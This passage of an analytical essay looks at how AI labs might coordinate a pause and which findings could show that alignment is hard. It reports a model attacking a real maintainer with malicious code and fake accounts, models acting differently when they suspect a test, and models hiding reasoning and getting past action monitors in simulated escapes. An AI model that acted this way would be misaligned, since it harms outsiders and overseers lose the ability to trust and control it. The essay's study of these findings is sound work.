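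Publicly announcing something everyone already knows can still change what people do. In the encyclopedia's example, two of the diners at a picnic have sauce on their faces. Each can see the other's face but not their own, so both know that at least one person is messy. The cook announces this and says he will keep ringing a bell until every messy diner has wiped their face. Nobody moves at the first ring. Each messy diner then reasons that the other would have wiped their face if they had seen only clean ones, so "my face must be messy too." Both wipe their faces at the second ring. Without the announcement, they could not have learned anything from seeing nobody move at the first ring.

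### The generals and the computers

The coordinated attack problem is the standard illustration of how hard it is to get common knowledge. Morris and Shin (1996) go through it step by step in *Approximate Common Knowledge and Co-ordination*. Two generals are camped on either side of an enemy. They win if both attack while the enemy is unprepared, but if one attacks alone, that division loses badly. Only the first general knows whether the enemy is prepared, and the two can communicate only by messengers, who may get lost or captured.

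The first general sends a message to attack, but he can't be sure it arrived, so he waits for a confirmation. The second general sends one, but he can't be sure it arrived either, so he waits for a confirmation of the confirmation. If neither general will risk attacking alone, no number of messages is enough for them to attack, because the sender of the last message can't be sure it arrived.

Rubinstein (1989) showed in *The Electronic Mail Game* that two generals may still fail to coordinate even if each would attack on good odds rather than certainty. To apply the game to the two labs, suppose both start out thinking the risk is equally likely to be 10 percent or 70 percent, and A then runs tests and learns which it is. If it is 70 percent, A's computer sends a message to B's. Each computer automatically confirms every message it receives, and each message has a one in ten chance of getting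 lost. The exchange continues until a message is lost, which eventually happens. Each lab can see how many messages its own computer has sent and received.

1. If A learns that the risk is 10 percent, it races whatever B does.
2. If B receives nothing, the likeliest explanation, at 91 percent, is that the risk is 10 percent and A is racing. B races.
3. Suppose the risk is 70 percent, and A sends its message and hears nothing back. There is a 53 percent chance that the message got lost, in which case B is racing, and a 47 percent chance that B's confirmation did. So B is at most 47 percent likely to pause. A needs 60 percent, so it races.
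4. Suppose B received the message, and its confirmation gets no answer. There is a 53 percent chance that the confirmation got lost, which puts A in the position of step 3. B races.

By the same reasoning, the labs still race after ten messages, or a thousand. Both have known that the risk is 70 percent since the first message arrived, and after a few more, each knows that the other knows, and knows that the other knows that. But by Aumann's test the 70 percent risk is still not common knowledge, because a chain of situations always leads back to the one in which the risk is only 10 percent and A never sent anything.

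### How much belief is enough

People plan joint ventures without first establishing common knowledge, and theory can explain why this works. *Approximating common knowledge with common beliefs* (Monderer and Samet, 1989) replaces knowledge with belief of a given strength. Something is "common 0.6-belief" if everyone thinks it at least 60 percent likely, everyone thinks it at least 60 percent likely that everyone thinks so, and so on. Morris and Shin explain that if each player strictly prefers to do their part when the facts are common knowledge, they will also do it when the facts are only common belief, provided the belief is strong enough.

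How strong the common belief must be depends on the payoffs. In Morris and Shin's model, a general gets 1 for a joint victory, −M for a defeat and 0 for staying put, so a general should attack if the other is at least M/(M + 1) likely to attack. For the two labs, at a risk of 70 percent, a lab that pauses gains 10 if the other pauses too and loses 15 if the other races, so M is 1.5 and M/(M + 1) is 0.6. If each lab is sure of the evidence and unsure only of the other, both can therefore sensibly pause when it is common belief, at a strength just above 0.6, that the risk is 70 percent.

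The computers fail this test because each automatic confirmation creates new uncertainty about whether it arrived. Morris and Shin show that a simpler system does better. A sends one message, and there are no confirmations. A is then 90 percent sure that the message arrived, well above the required 60 percent, so it pauses without waiting for an answer. B pauses when it receives the message, knowing that A has already decided to pause. This works as long as fewer than 40 percent of messages get lost.

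Evidence of a very high risk also helps, because it lowers the confidence each lab needs that the other will pause. At a risk of 80 percent, a lab needs only 33 percent confidence, so the 47 percent in step 3 is enough. Even with the automatic confirmations, it is then stable for A to pause whenever its tests come out badly and for B to pause whenever it receives a message. The required confidence drops below one half when the risk passes about 73 percent, and poor communication is then much less of an obstacle.

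But common belief only makes a joint pause possible. If both labs know that the risk is 70 percent, and know that they both know it, but each still expects the other to race, both will race and confirm each other's expectations.

Morris and Shin also find that much of the difficulty goes away if the generals can bind themselves to a plan in advance. One message is then enough, because nobody reconsiders at the last moment. A conditional commitment that a lab could not back out of would work the same way, and its rivals would need to know far less about what it expects. Something like this already happens inside companies. Karnofsky writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic's policy created common knowledge within the company that it meant to make its models hard to "jailbreak" (trick into giving forbidden help). The work depended on many teams with different managers and priorities,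 and he thinks the result was better than it would have been without such a policy. Unlike rival companies, though, those teams had a common employer and an official whose job was to hold them to the goal.

Uncertainty about timing can prevent coordination even when no message gets lost. In Morris and Shin's version of the generals' problem, messengers always arrive, either at once or after a short delay, but the generals have no synchronised clocks. If every moment of attacking alone harms a general, each will wait a little longer than the other, and neither will ever attack. Labs share a calendar, so an agreement to pause could avoid this problem by naming a date. The problem would return if each lab agreed to stop only when it saw the others stop.

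Lederman (2017), in *Two Paradoxes of Common Knowledge*, also raises a more basic objection to the puzzle. Attacking after a few messages seems perfectly sensible, and in experiments many people make the equivalent choice. The proof that they shouldn't assumes common knowledge that everyone is rational. Without that assumption, the argument can fail. If the first general thinks the second may be irrational and attack after one message whatever the odds, it makes sense for the first to attack too. A third party who knows that the first general thinks this also has reason to expect an attack, and the same reasoning applies to anyone who knows what the third party knows, and so on.

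For the labs, the equivalent of the hothead is a company that would pause on principle. If A thinks B may be such a company, A's confidence that B will pause can rise above 0.6 without the two exchanging assurances. OpenAI's two-week pause in August 2026, while its main rival carried on, may have mattered in this way, because it showed that a leading lab would sometimes stop even when, on a simple calculation, continuing would be more profitable.

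*Contra Common Knowledge*, an essay on an online forum for alignment researchers, goes further and argues that common knowledge never occurs in the real world, because somebody always misses the post that everyone is supposed to have read. It also argues that common knowledge matters less than people say. Monderer and Samet's result largely answers the first point, since strong common belief is enough. The result also means that a company does not need perfect assurance from its rivals to sensibly stop.

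### What people do in experiments

In *The psychology of coordination and common knowledge* (2014), Kyle Thomas, Peter DeScioli, Omar Haque and Steven Pinker tested whether people notice these distinctions. They ran four experiments on 1,033 people, according to Pacific Standard's *Common Knowledge Makes Us More Cooperative*. In the design, as described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Uncommon Insights Into Common Knowledge*, participants imagined they were bakers who could make either dinner rolls for a small, safe profit or hot dog buns for a larger one. The buns would earn that profit only if the butcher made hot dogs that day, and the butcher would do so only if the price was high enough.

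The experimenters varied how the news of the price travelled:

- With private knowledge, a messenger told the baker the price, and the baker had no reason to think the butcher had heard it. About 10 percent made buns.
- With shared knowledge, the messenger told both. In one version the butcher didn't know that the baker knew. In another the butcher knew that, but didn't know that the baker knew it. Just under half of these bakers made buns.
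- With common knowledge, a loudspeaker announced the price to everyone. About 90 percent made buns.

The bakers in the middle group knew the price of hot dogs and knew that the butcher knew it, which roughly matches two labs that have both read the same test results. Doubt alone still led around half of them to take the safe option, a large share, although the strict theory would predict a larger one. This result is only a rough guide to what a lab would do, since the participants had little at stake and nobody disputed the price.

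People seem to infer common knowledge from a public event by a shortcut. In *Recursive mentalizing and public salience in the perception of common knowledge*, De Freitas, Huang and Pinker (2026) showed participants videos in which two security guards saw a coffee spill, either in full view of each other or each from a hiding place. They then asked whether one could attribute to the guards a belief with 18 layers of "he knows that she knows". Nobody can follow such a belief, yet 89.5 percent agreed when the guards had seen each other, against 17.5 percent when they had not. People treat a public event as "out there", and from that they infer as many layers as they are asked about.

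The 17.5 percent were wrong, and their mistake could do harm. Participants in the same study often thought the hidden guards knew something about what each other knew, when the guards knew nothing about it. An executive who has spent months reading alarming test results could similarly assume that everyone in the industry is alarmed, and that everyone knows it.

### The July statement and the September endorsements

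Before the summer of 2026, an employee of a frontier developer could privately think the industry might need to slow down but have little idea how many people at rival companies agreed. *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement that employees of several companies signed in July, changed that. John Schulman, chief scientist of the developer Thinking Machines, said he signed because it "helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms". He added that labs should start designing such mechanisms voluntarily, before the government gets involved.

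A public list of names creates common knowledge better than a private survey would. Each company's management might have learned the same thing from a survey, but nobody would have known who else had seen the results. Everyone who read the statement could see that the chief scientists of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta's AI division had signed, and each of those scientists could see that the others had. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed it as companies. He quotes a count from the evening of July 28, based on staff numbers from LinkedIn, in which 9.8 percent of Anthropic's employees, 3.3 percent of OpenAI's and 1.9 percent of Google's AI staff had signed. So the statement revealed much more about the leading scientists than about everyone else. Elon Musk's company, xAI, was absent.

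The statement that became common knowledge was fairly weak. The signatories asked for tools that would make it possible to slow down, and many were careful to go no further. People with different views signed the same sentence. Dean Ball of OpenAI wrote that he didn't know whether or when a slowdown might be necessary, but that failing to plan for one would be negligent. Leo Gao, also of OpenAI, wrote that "to survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race".

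Mowshowitz thinks the drafters left the danger vague on purpose, and were right to, because a blunter text would have attracted fewer and less important signatories. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that expects advanced AI to be catastrophic, objects to the result. He suspects that readers will take "address emerging risks" to mean today's models breaking out of test environments, while many signatories meant that future systems might wipe out humanity. If that is right, the signatories all know that they all accepted the wording, but not how much danger the others had in mind. This hardly matters for a request to build tools, but a trigger requires people to agree on what the words commit them to.

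The heads of the companies came closer to promising something on September 12. Berkowitz (2026) gives the order of events in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. At 10 a.m. Eastern time, Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay calling for a slower pace. About an hour later Musk, who had stayed out of earlier industry-wide calls to slow down, quoted it and wrote that "Dario is right". At 12:30 p.m. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that "we need to pace the frontier". At 7 p.m. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind wrote that the details needed working through but the direction was correct.

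These replies served the same purpose as the generals' confirmations, but nobody had to wonder whether a message had arrived. Each reply was public and referred to Amodei's essay, so anyone could see that the others had seen it. After nine hours, it was about as close to common knowledge as is possible in practice that the leaders of four competing developers had said they favoured going slower.

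What the executives said is weaker evidence of what they will do. In the two-lab example, a lab that secretly means to race gets 30 if its rival pauses and 15 if its rival doesn't, so it has a reason to announce that it is willing to pause. The executives also had a political reason to say so. The midterm elections were 51 days away, legislators were calling for action on AI, and Berkowitz suggests that putting safety first in public may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others. David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that if they didn't, people would know they had only wanted favourable regulation or an election stunt.

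One announcement that day involved a costly decision, not only a statement. In an interview released on the Saturday, Altman said that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public that year because it had too much safety work to do, though the company may well have had other reasons for waiting.

The word they all endorsed creates a further difficulty, because a lab can pause or not pause, but it can pace itself to any degree. Cheng (2026), in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*, lists Amodei's proposals: outside evaluators working inside the companies, common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress among companies in democratic countries, and cooperation with authoritarian governments as far as possible. The proposals don't specify how much slower anyone should go. Morris and Shin model this kind of choice with two friends who want to meet somewhere along a street,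 ideally at the open-air end on dry days and the indoor end on wet ones. One can see the weather, and the other has a forecast that is nearly always right. On a dry day the first friend moves slightly towards the indoor end, in case the forecast was wrong. The second expects this and moves too, and the adjustments continue until they might as well meet at the same spot whatever the weather. Strong common belief, which was enough for a choice between two actions, is not enough when the actions lie on a continuous scale.

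The labs are not quite in that position, because a lab may have its own reasons to go slower when the danger is greater, which would keep its choice tied to the evidence. The comparison still suggests that rivals will find it easier to coordinate on a few fixed responses, such as stopping a particular kind of training run, than on a promise to slow down in proportion to the risk.

### Knowing that others are worried, and knowing that they will stop

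Common knowledge of danger can exist without common knowledge of willingness to pause, and vice versa. The September endorsements mostly created common knowledge of willingness to pause. Amodei's essay warned that AI agents could take over the internet, perhaps within six months, but the three executives who backed it did not endorse a probability, and Hassabis endorsed only a general direction.

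In the two-lab example, neither kind is enough alone. If both labs know that the risk is 70 percent but neither knows whether the other is willing to stop, racing and pausing are both stable, as before. Suppose instead that B has promised to pause but still privately puts the risk at 10 percent. A has good reason to doubt the promise, since B expects 90 from racing against a pausing A and only 40 from keeping its word. Without penalties, a promise is believable when the lab making it would be worse off breaking it, and that depends on how dangerous the lab thinks racing is. So to rely on its rival's willingness to stop, a lab also has to know what the rival believes about the risk.

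Once people agree about the stakes, willingness to cooperate matters a great deal. In *Cooperation and Shared Beliefs about Trust in the Assurance Game*, participants played a game with the same structure as the two labs' game at 70 percent, in which cooperating pays best if the other player cooperates too. The experimenters labelled players as high or low in trust. When a partner's label was common knowledge, participants cooperated 67 percent of the time if the label was high and 27 percent if it was low. When a participant's own label was common knowledge, those labelled high cooperated 59 percent of the time and those labelled low 25 percent, presumably because they expected their partners to act on the label.

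A company's public reputation could work like that second kind of label. If everyone believes that Anthropic will pause when its rivals do, Anthropic has more reason to expect them to pause, and so more reason to pause itself. But Anthropic's 2026 policy change moved away from hard commitments, and Karnofsky, speaking for himself in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, wrote that it is not good to get responsible developers to slow down alone when others won't. This gives rivals less reason to expect Anthropic to pause before they do.

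### Is this a coordination problem at all?

Everything above assumes that the labs would like to stop together and are held back by doubt. Karnofsky rejects that assumption and doesn't think of the race to powerful AI as a coordination problem. He does value common knowledge about AI's risks and possible remedies, and lists building it among the original goals of policies like Anthropic's. But bringing about a substantial voluntary pause was never a core goal.

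The two-lab example suggests two ways he could be right. First, some developers would race even if they were certain that everyone else would pause. A lab that puts the risk at 10 percent would do so, as would one that puts it at 40 percent and faces no penalty for cheating, so assurances would not change what either does. Second, there are more than two labs. Suppose A has five rivals, and any one of them could spoil the pause by racing. If each is independently 90 percent likely to pause, the chance that all five do is 59 percent, just under the 60 percent that A needs.

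Katja Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, asks what exactly makes the AI arms race hard to stop, beyond the abstract claim that arms races are. She points out that four of the people in it, Altman, Musk, Hassabis and Amodei, themselves say that AI poses a huge and imminent risk, and that they are rich, powerful and clever. If they talked and decided that they wanted to pause together, she asks, would they really be unable to bring in the other people they needed, or to work out how to check on each other? Grace grants that China's leader would have to be one of those people, and asks whether the obstacle there is that he would refuse to talk or that he wants nothing the others could offer.

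The four executives Grace names are the same four who publicly endorsed a slower pace within nine hours on September 12, apparently without much difficulty. This somewhat supports Grace, because it shows that the heads of these companies can at least say the same thing when one of them goes first. But at the end of November OpenAI was still proposing that developers agree on limits. Executives may also have less freedom than Grace's question implies. A company that depends on investors who expect rapid progress may not be able to stop just because its chief executive wants to, and antitrust law is a further obstacle.

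Who is right in this disagreement depends on what each developer would do if it were sure the others would pause. If Hassabis and Amodei meant what they said in January about supporting a pause that every competitor joined, each of their companies needs assurance that the other would pause too, and public commitments with a date and a way to verify them could do much to provide it. Karnofsky's view better fits developers who doubt the danger or haven't said they would support such a pause, and one such developer may be enough to keep the others racing.

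China is the hardest case for both views. Berkowitz reports that nobody there was having a similar change of heart in September. Amodei limits his offer to slow down for this reason, writing in his essay that companies in democratic countries can slow down only as much as their lead over Chinese projects allows. Everyone can now read that condition, so Chinese developers know that American companies plan to stop slowing down once the gap closes.

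## Which findings could show every party that alignment is hard?

Before two labs can rely on each other's promises to pause, they need a finding that raises both labs' estimates of the danger, including the less worried lab's. Few findings about the difficulty of alignment do this.

A finding can trigger coordinated commitments only if it meets three requirements. Others, including rivals, must be able to reproduce it. It must be hard to fake or explain away. And it must be much more likely to appear if alignment is hard than if alignment is easy. People often overlook this last requirement, and simple arithmetic shows how demanding it is.

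### How far a finding moves a sceptic

Suppose testers discover a kind of misbehaviour that had an 80 percent chance of appearing if alignment is hard and a 40 percent chance if it is easy. The finding is twice as likely if alignment is hard, and this ratio determines how far it should shift anyone's opinion. A person's new odds are their earlier odds multiplied by the ratio. A sceptic who thought there was a 10 percent chance that alignment is hard moves from odds of 1:9 to 2:9, or 18 percent. A worrier who started at 70 percent moves from 7:3 to 14:3, or 82 percent.

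Both people have accepted the finding and drawn the right conclusion from it, but they still disagree about what to do. With no threat of penalties, a lab in the two-lab example wanted to join a pause only when the risk of catastrophe passed 60 percent. If we assume for simplicity that hard alignment means catastrophe and easy alignment means none, the same threshold applies to the probability that alignment is hard. The worrier had already passed it before the finding, and the sceptic is still far below it. To reach 60 percent, or odds of 3 to 2, the sceptic would need a finding that is 13.5 times as likely if alignment is hard as if it is easy. A finding with an 80 percent chance of appearing if alignment is hard could have only a 6 percent chance of appearing if it is easy.

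Several weaker findings can together be enough, but only if they are independent. For example, four independent findings with a likelihood ratio of 2 each give a combined ratio of 16, which is enough. Four tests that one team builds around one scenario may share a flaw, and a sceptic who suspects the flaw will count them as one test.

The same calculation must account for doubts about a finding's quality. Suppose the sceptic sees a 10 percent chance that the result is an artefact, which the test would have produced whether or not alignment is hard. The finding is then only about 5 times likelier if alignment is hard, down from 13.5 times, and the sceptic's confidence that alignment is hard rises only to 37 percent. With that much doubt, even an otherwise perfect test could not raise it past 53 percent. Replicating a finding can therefore persuade the sceptic more than a more alarming result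 would. If a second laboratory repeats the work and the doubt falls to 1 percent, the original finding raises the sceptic's confidence to 56 percent.

Real sceptics may start well below 10 percent. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024) reports on an adversarial collaboration that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2023. Eleven people who were worried about AI and eleven who were not spent weeks discussing the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, and trying to find out why they disagreed. At the end, the worried group's median estimate was 20 percent and the sceptics' was 0.12 percent, both close to where they had started. Somebody who starts at 0.12 percent would need a finding about 1,250 times more likely in the bad case than otherwise to reach 60 percent.

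The participants also looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would bring the two groups closer. The best one was whether METR or a similar body would report that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. By the participants' own forecasts, learning the answer would narrow a gap of about twenty percentage points by only about one. That question is also about a model's capabilities, and evidence about capabilities is much easier to agree on.

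### A finding that did change minds

The clearest example is Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic judged too dangerous to release to the public. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei writes that for years most policymakers and companies were hard to persuade that AI needed anything but a hands-off approach. Then Mythos Preview showed how serious a threat frontier models posed to computer security. Amodei says this proved "beyond doubt" that AI models are tools of global and national strategic consequence, and that many policymakers have since become more open to acting.

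The finding meets all three requirements. When a model discovers a weakness in software, the software's owner can check that it exists. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, ran its own evaluation of Mythos Preview and reports a significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks. A model without the skill would almost never pass such a test, so the likelihood ratio is very large, and even someone who starts at 0.12 percent has to raise their estimate.

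But the finding established a capability. Amodei says only that serious risks from AI systems acting on their own against people's wishes "may not be far behind". According to Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules*, Anthropic called Mythos Preview its best-aligned model to date, but said in the same document that it probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk of any model the company had released. Anthropic compared this to mountaineering, where clients follow an expert guide into more dangerous places. Greater capability increases the harm an alignment failure could do, but it isn't evidence of how hard such failures are to prevent. To get that evidence, testers have to determine whether a model actually will misbehave, as AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* explains.

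### Staged demonstrations

Much of the evidence on alignment difficulty comes from scenarios that researchers construct to see whether a model will misbehave. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic (2026) ran such simulations on models from six developers: itself, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. Such demonstrations are fairly easy to reproduce, since anyone with access to the models can run them again. Testing several developers' models also weakens a rival's most natural excuse, that the developer who raised the alarm had trained its own model badly.

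A single example of misbehaviour is weak evidence because researchers search for such examples. Anthropic describes its results as what it finds when it actively looks for substantial misalignment. Even a well-aligned model that misbehaves in only 1 percent of scenarios has a 99 percent chance of failing at least once if a team tries 500. Such a search is therefore almost as likely to produce a frightening transcript from a well-aligned model as from a badly aligned one. The failure rate across a set of scenarios chosen in advance is more informative.

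Christopher Summerfield and colleagues, many of them at AISI, made a broader version of this complaint in *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025). In the 1970s several teams taught apes to sign and reported that they were using language. Herbert Terrace, who ran one of these projects with a chimpanzee named Nim, reviewed the video recordings and concluded that Nim had mostly been copying his teachers. Summerfield and colleagues see similar problems in research on AI "scheming", in which a model covertly pursues goals its developers don't want. They object to reliance on striking anecdotes, missing control conditions, vague theories of what would count as scheming, and language that too readily attributes human motives to models. They want better experiments, but don't claim that the danger is imaginary.

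Where this criticism applies, a finding is almost useless as a trigger. An anecdote without a control doesn't show how often the same thing would happen if alignment were easy, so nobody can work out how much more likely it is if alignment is hard.

Engineers don't need a theory of a model's motives before they worry about harmful behaviour, and a single demonstration is enough to refute the claim that a trained model would never behave that way. Both points justify precautions with the model in question, but they do less to show that alignment is hard, because better training might remove the behaviour. Reporting reassuring results as well as alarming ones helps more. Souly, Kirk and colleagues, in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, tested whether four frontier models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants. They found no confirmed case of sabotage, though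 two Claude models often refused to take part in such research.

### The July 2026 incident

In an unstaged incident at AISI on July 28, 2026, the security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving AISI's research systems during a routine test of hacking ability. Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, was supposed to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, but it targeted real people instead. In the worst case, according to AISI (2026), it submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. No real-world harm resulted. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs, and adds that AISI had deliberately left internet access on and that the model was running without its usual cyber safeguards.

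An incident like this is hard to fake but easy to explain away. The maintainer was a real person, not part of a researcher's script, and *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that Anthropic called the behaviour severe, despite having good reason to play it down. But AISI told Cyber Daily that it had set up the tasks incorrectly, without an apparent solution, and that this pushed the models towards more transgressive ideas. The testers also hadn't told the models to avoid deceiving people, because they thought alignment training made that unnecessary. Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American in *AI agents went rogue again* that a lack of monitoring was the common failure in this and similar incidents at other organisations, including OpenAI's with Hugging Face. A sceptic can accept all of this and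 conclude only that AISI should run its tests more carefully.

The most charitable explanation was that Mythos 5 believed its targets were part of the exercise, since it had called them "personas" during the attack. If so, the incident would be weak evidence about alignment. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation at AISI in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*. They replayed the incident from just before the attack, with a simulated internet, and edited the summary of earlier work from which the model resumed its task. The edited summary contained up to 16 separate clarifications that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test.

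Mythos 5 carried on with the attack in every run, even with all 16 clarifications in place. If a misunderstanding had caused the attack, the clarifications should have stopped it. When asked directly in separate runs, the model correctly said more often than not that attacking would harm a real person and was outside its task, once the summary contained about four clarifications. When the researchers added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Summerfield and colleagues had asked for this sort of controlled comparison, and it makes a misunderstanding a much less plausible explanation. Järviniemi and colleagues think the model used "motivated reasoning", meaning that it tended to reach whatever conclusion allowed it to finish the task. They suspect that training rewarded this, but say their evidence for the cause is indirect because they don't know how Anthropic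 trained the model.

They then tested eight models in 100 invented scenarios of the same type. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 percent of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did so in 32 percent. Two other models did so in 7 or 8 percent of runs, and the remaining four in 1 percent or fewer. Because models from more than one company behaved this way, a single bad training run can't explain it.

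Such tests don't show how common the behaviour is outside them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 481 million transcripts for more cases like the four in which Claude models had entered real systems during earlier tests. The search found no others of similar severity. That will reassure sceptics, but people who are more worried will point out that an earlier, narrower search had missed one of the four, and that the later one relied on Claude to review the transcripts.

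### When a model suspects a test

Results from the newest models give the sceptic even more support. Anthropic's later releases, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5, almost never attacked anyone in the 100 scenarios. A serious problem appeared in one model, the developer learned about it, and within months it was nearly gone, which is what one would expect if alignment is easy.

Järviniemi and colleagues are unwilling to draw this conclusion, because the newer models had also become much more likely to suspect that somebody was testing their alignment. Mythos 5 raised the possibility in only 2 percent of runs. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or greater awareness of being tested explains the improvement. The two organisations had shared full transcripts with a small number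 of researchers on each side and discussed their findings as they went. This was in effect another adversarial collaboration, with far better data than the forecasters had in 2023, and it still left the most important question open. The low rates are evidence that alignment is easy if training fixed the problem, but evidence that it is hard if training mainly produced models that recognise a test, because the rates would then be hiding a failed fix.

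Passing a safety test is much weaker evidence that alignment is easy if the model can recognise the test. Suppose a model passes 90 percent of the time if alignment is easy and 20 percent of the time if it is hard. Someone who thinks there is a 70 percent chance that alignment is hard should lower that estimate to 34 percent after a pass. If the model instead recognises the test nine times in ten, and always behaves well when it does, it passes 99 percent of the time in the easy case and 92 percent in the hard one. A pass should then lower the estimate only to 68 percent. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) makes a related criticism of developers who argue that a model is safe because they found no problems before releasing it. Aircraft engines are safe because of decisions that engineers made throughout their design, and the tests at the end are only one part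 of the argument for their safety.

Bad results can mislead for a different reason. A model may suspect that its surroundings are fake without suspecting that anyone is testing its alignment, and it may then behave worse than it would in a real situation, as a person might in a video game. In 89 percent of its runs, GPT-6 Astra stated in its reasoning that its tool outputs were fabricated. They were, so OpenAI can reasonably argue that the 32 percent figure overstates what Astra would do to real people.

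Järviniemi and colleagues answer that the attacks went beyond the model's instructions even if the targets were imaginary. They also point out that in July Mythos 5 described real people as simulated, and that OpenAI has found its models expressing the same suspicion in 0.76 percent of real internal use. They recommend that testers treat misbehaviour as important evidence even when the model calls its surroundings fake. That is sensible advice for a tester deciding whether a model is safe to release, but the evidence may not satisfy a rival deciding whether to stop work. If alignment is easy, these attacks are still less surprising than attacks on people the model believed were real.

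### Losing the ability to oversee models

Developers often use one AI model to monitor another by having it read the other's actions and the reasoning it writes as it works. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines a system's monitorability as how well people can tell what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. Researchers at rival companies have already agreed in print that monitorability matters. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), which describes written reasoning as a unique opportunity for safety, has co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and AISI.

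*Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026) drew on 25 expert interviews to assess how oversight was likely to change, and AISI warned that its foundations would probably erode unless somebody intervened. AISI then tracked the relevant properties in its tests of new models. In December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported that many of these properties were weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. Because AISI published its expectation before taking the measurements, the result is harder to dismiss as the product of combing through transcripts for something alarming.

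According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematical problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing down any working. The best earlier model had managed problems that would take about six minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their written reasoning when instructed to, although they struggled to keep this up over very long stretches. In simulated escapes from a restricted environment, they more often got past a monitor with access only to their actions. Mythos 5.2 refused to attempt to escape in most of its runs, and the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated steps. AISI still considers monitoring useful, but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

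Another tester could repeat these measurements, and a developer can hardly argue that a model solved a difficult problem by accident without writing out its reasoning. This is the best evidence available on two of the three requirements. It does badly on the third, because a perfectly well-behaved model would also get better at silent reasoning. If silent reasoning improves at the same rate whether alignment is hard or easy, the sceptic's estimate stays at 10 percent.

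Losing oversight should still change what the sceptic is willing to risk. Somebody who thinks alignment is probably easy may be relying on monitoring to catch the exceptions, and would then have less protection against them. Companies could therefore make the loss of oversight a condition for stopping, without first agreeing on how hard alignment is. The first limit in OpenAI's November proposal was a step in this direction. The parties would have to choose the level of monitorability at which to stop, but they would be arguing about something they could all measure.

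The decline also threatens the other kinds of evidence. Järviniemi and colleagues write that reading the model's reasoning was crucial to understanding the July incident. Someone investigating a similar incident two years from now may have much less of it to read. Labs could then remain in the grey zone, where nobody can show convincingly that the risk is either low or high, even as their models become more dangerous.

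### Fixes that keep failing

If alignment is hard, fixes will keep failing as models become more capable, so the most direct evidence would be a record of attempted fixes and whether they lasted. Suppose a fix has a 70 percent chance of lasting into the next generation of models if alignment is easy and a 30 percent chance if it is hard. One failure would raise the sceptic's estimate of the chance that alignment is hard from 10 percent to 21 percent. Two failures would raise it to 38 percent, three to 59 percent and four to 77 percent. The same record could also reassure the worrier, whose estimate would fall from 70 percent to 16 percent after three successes. Staged demonstrations and incidents can't provide that reassurance, and people on both sides might be more willing to agree to a test that could prove them right.

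The record so far is short and mixed. In AISI's 100 scenarios, Anthropic's models improved after Mythos 5, subject to the doubt about test awareness, while OpenAI's got steadily worse. GPT-5.5 never tried to deliver an attack, GPT-5.6 Sol tried in 7 percent of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 32 percent. In a separate study in July of models cheating in its hacking tests, AISI found that every model cheated some of the time, with no clear trend as capability increased. It concluded that the details of training, including alignment training, substantially affect this behaviour. This is mildly encouraging, because it means better training may be enough. The reasons models gave for holding back are less encouraging. Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 stopped short of an attack mostly because they had run into practical obstacles or expected to, and a more capable model with the same training would find fewer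 obstacles.

Repeated failures at one company would be weak evidence that alignment is hard, since the company may only have rushed its fixes. Failures would be more convincing if several developers tried different methods on the same problem, said in advance what would count as success, and let outsiders test the results with scenarios that none of the developers had seen. Even these tests would miss some important behaviour. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview a 24-hour alignment review before using it widely as an agent inside the company. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* points out that the most concerning behaviour emerged only later, while the company was monitoring that use. The evidence would therefore also have to cover what models do over months of real work, which only the developers can see when a model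 is unreleased.

Building a record of four failed fixes would also take time. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers, who risk locking in measures that don't work if they act early and leaving society exposed if they wait for conclusive data. Waiting for four failed fixes clearly runs the second risk. Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June 2026, and AISI had tested Mythos 5.2 by the beginning of December, so new models arrive quickly enough for the record to build up within a year or two. But each entry would describe a more capable model than the last, so the failure that finally convinced the sceptic would occur in the most capable model so far.

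## How do disputes over evidence stall a commitment?

Suppose the three households test their well and the laboratory finds 12 micrograms of arsenic per litre. They promised to stop using the well if the water "proves unsafe". The nearest other water is an hour's walk away, so each of them has a reason to hope that the result doesn't count. They can argue about four things:

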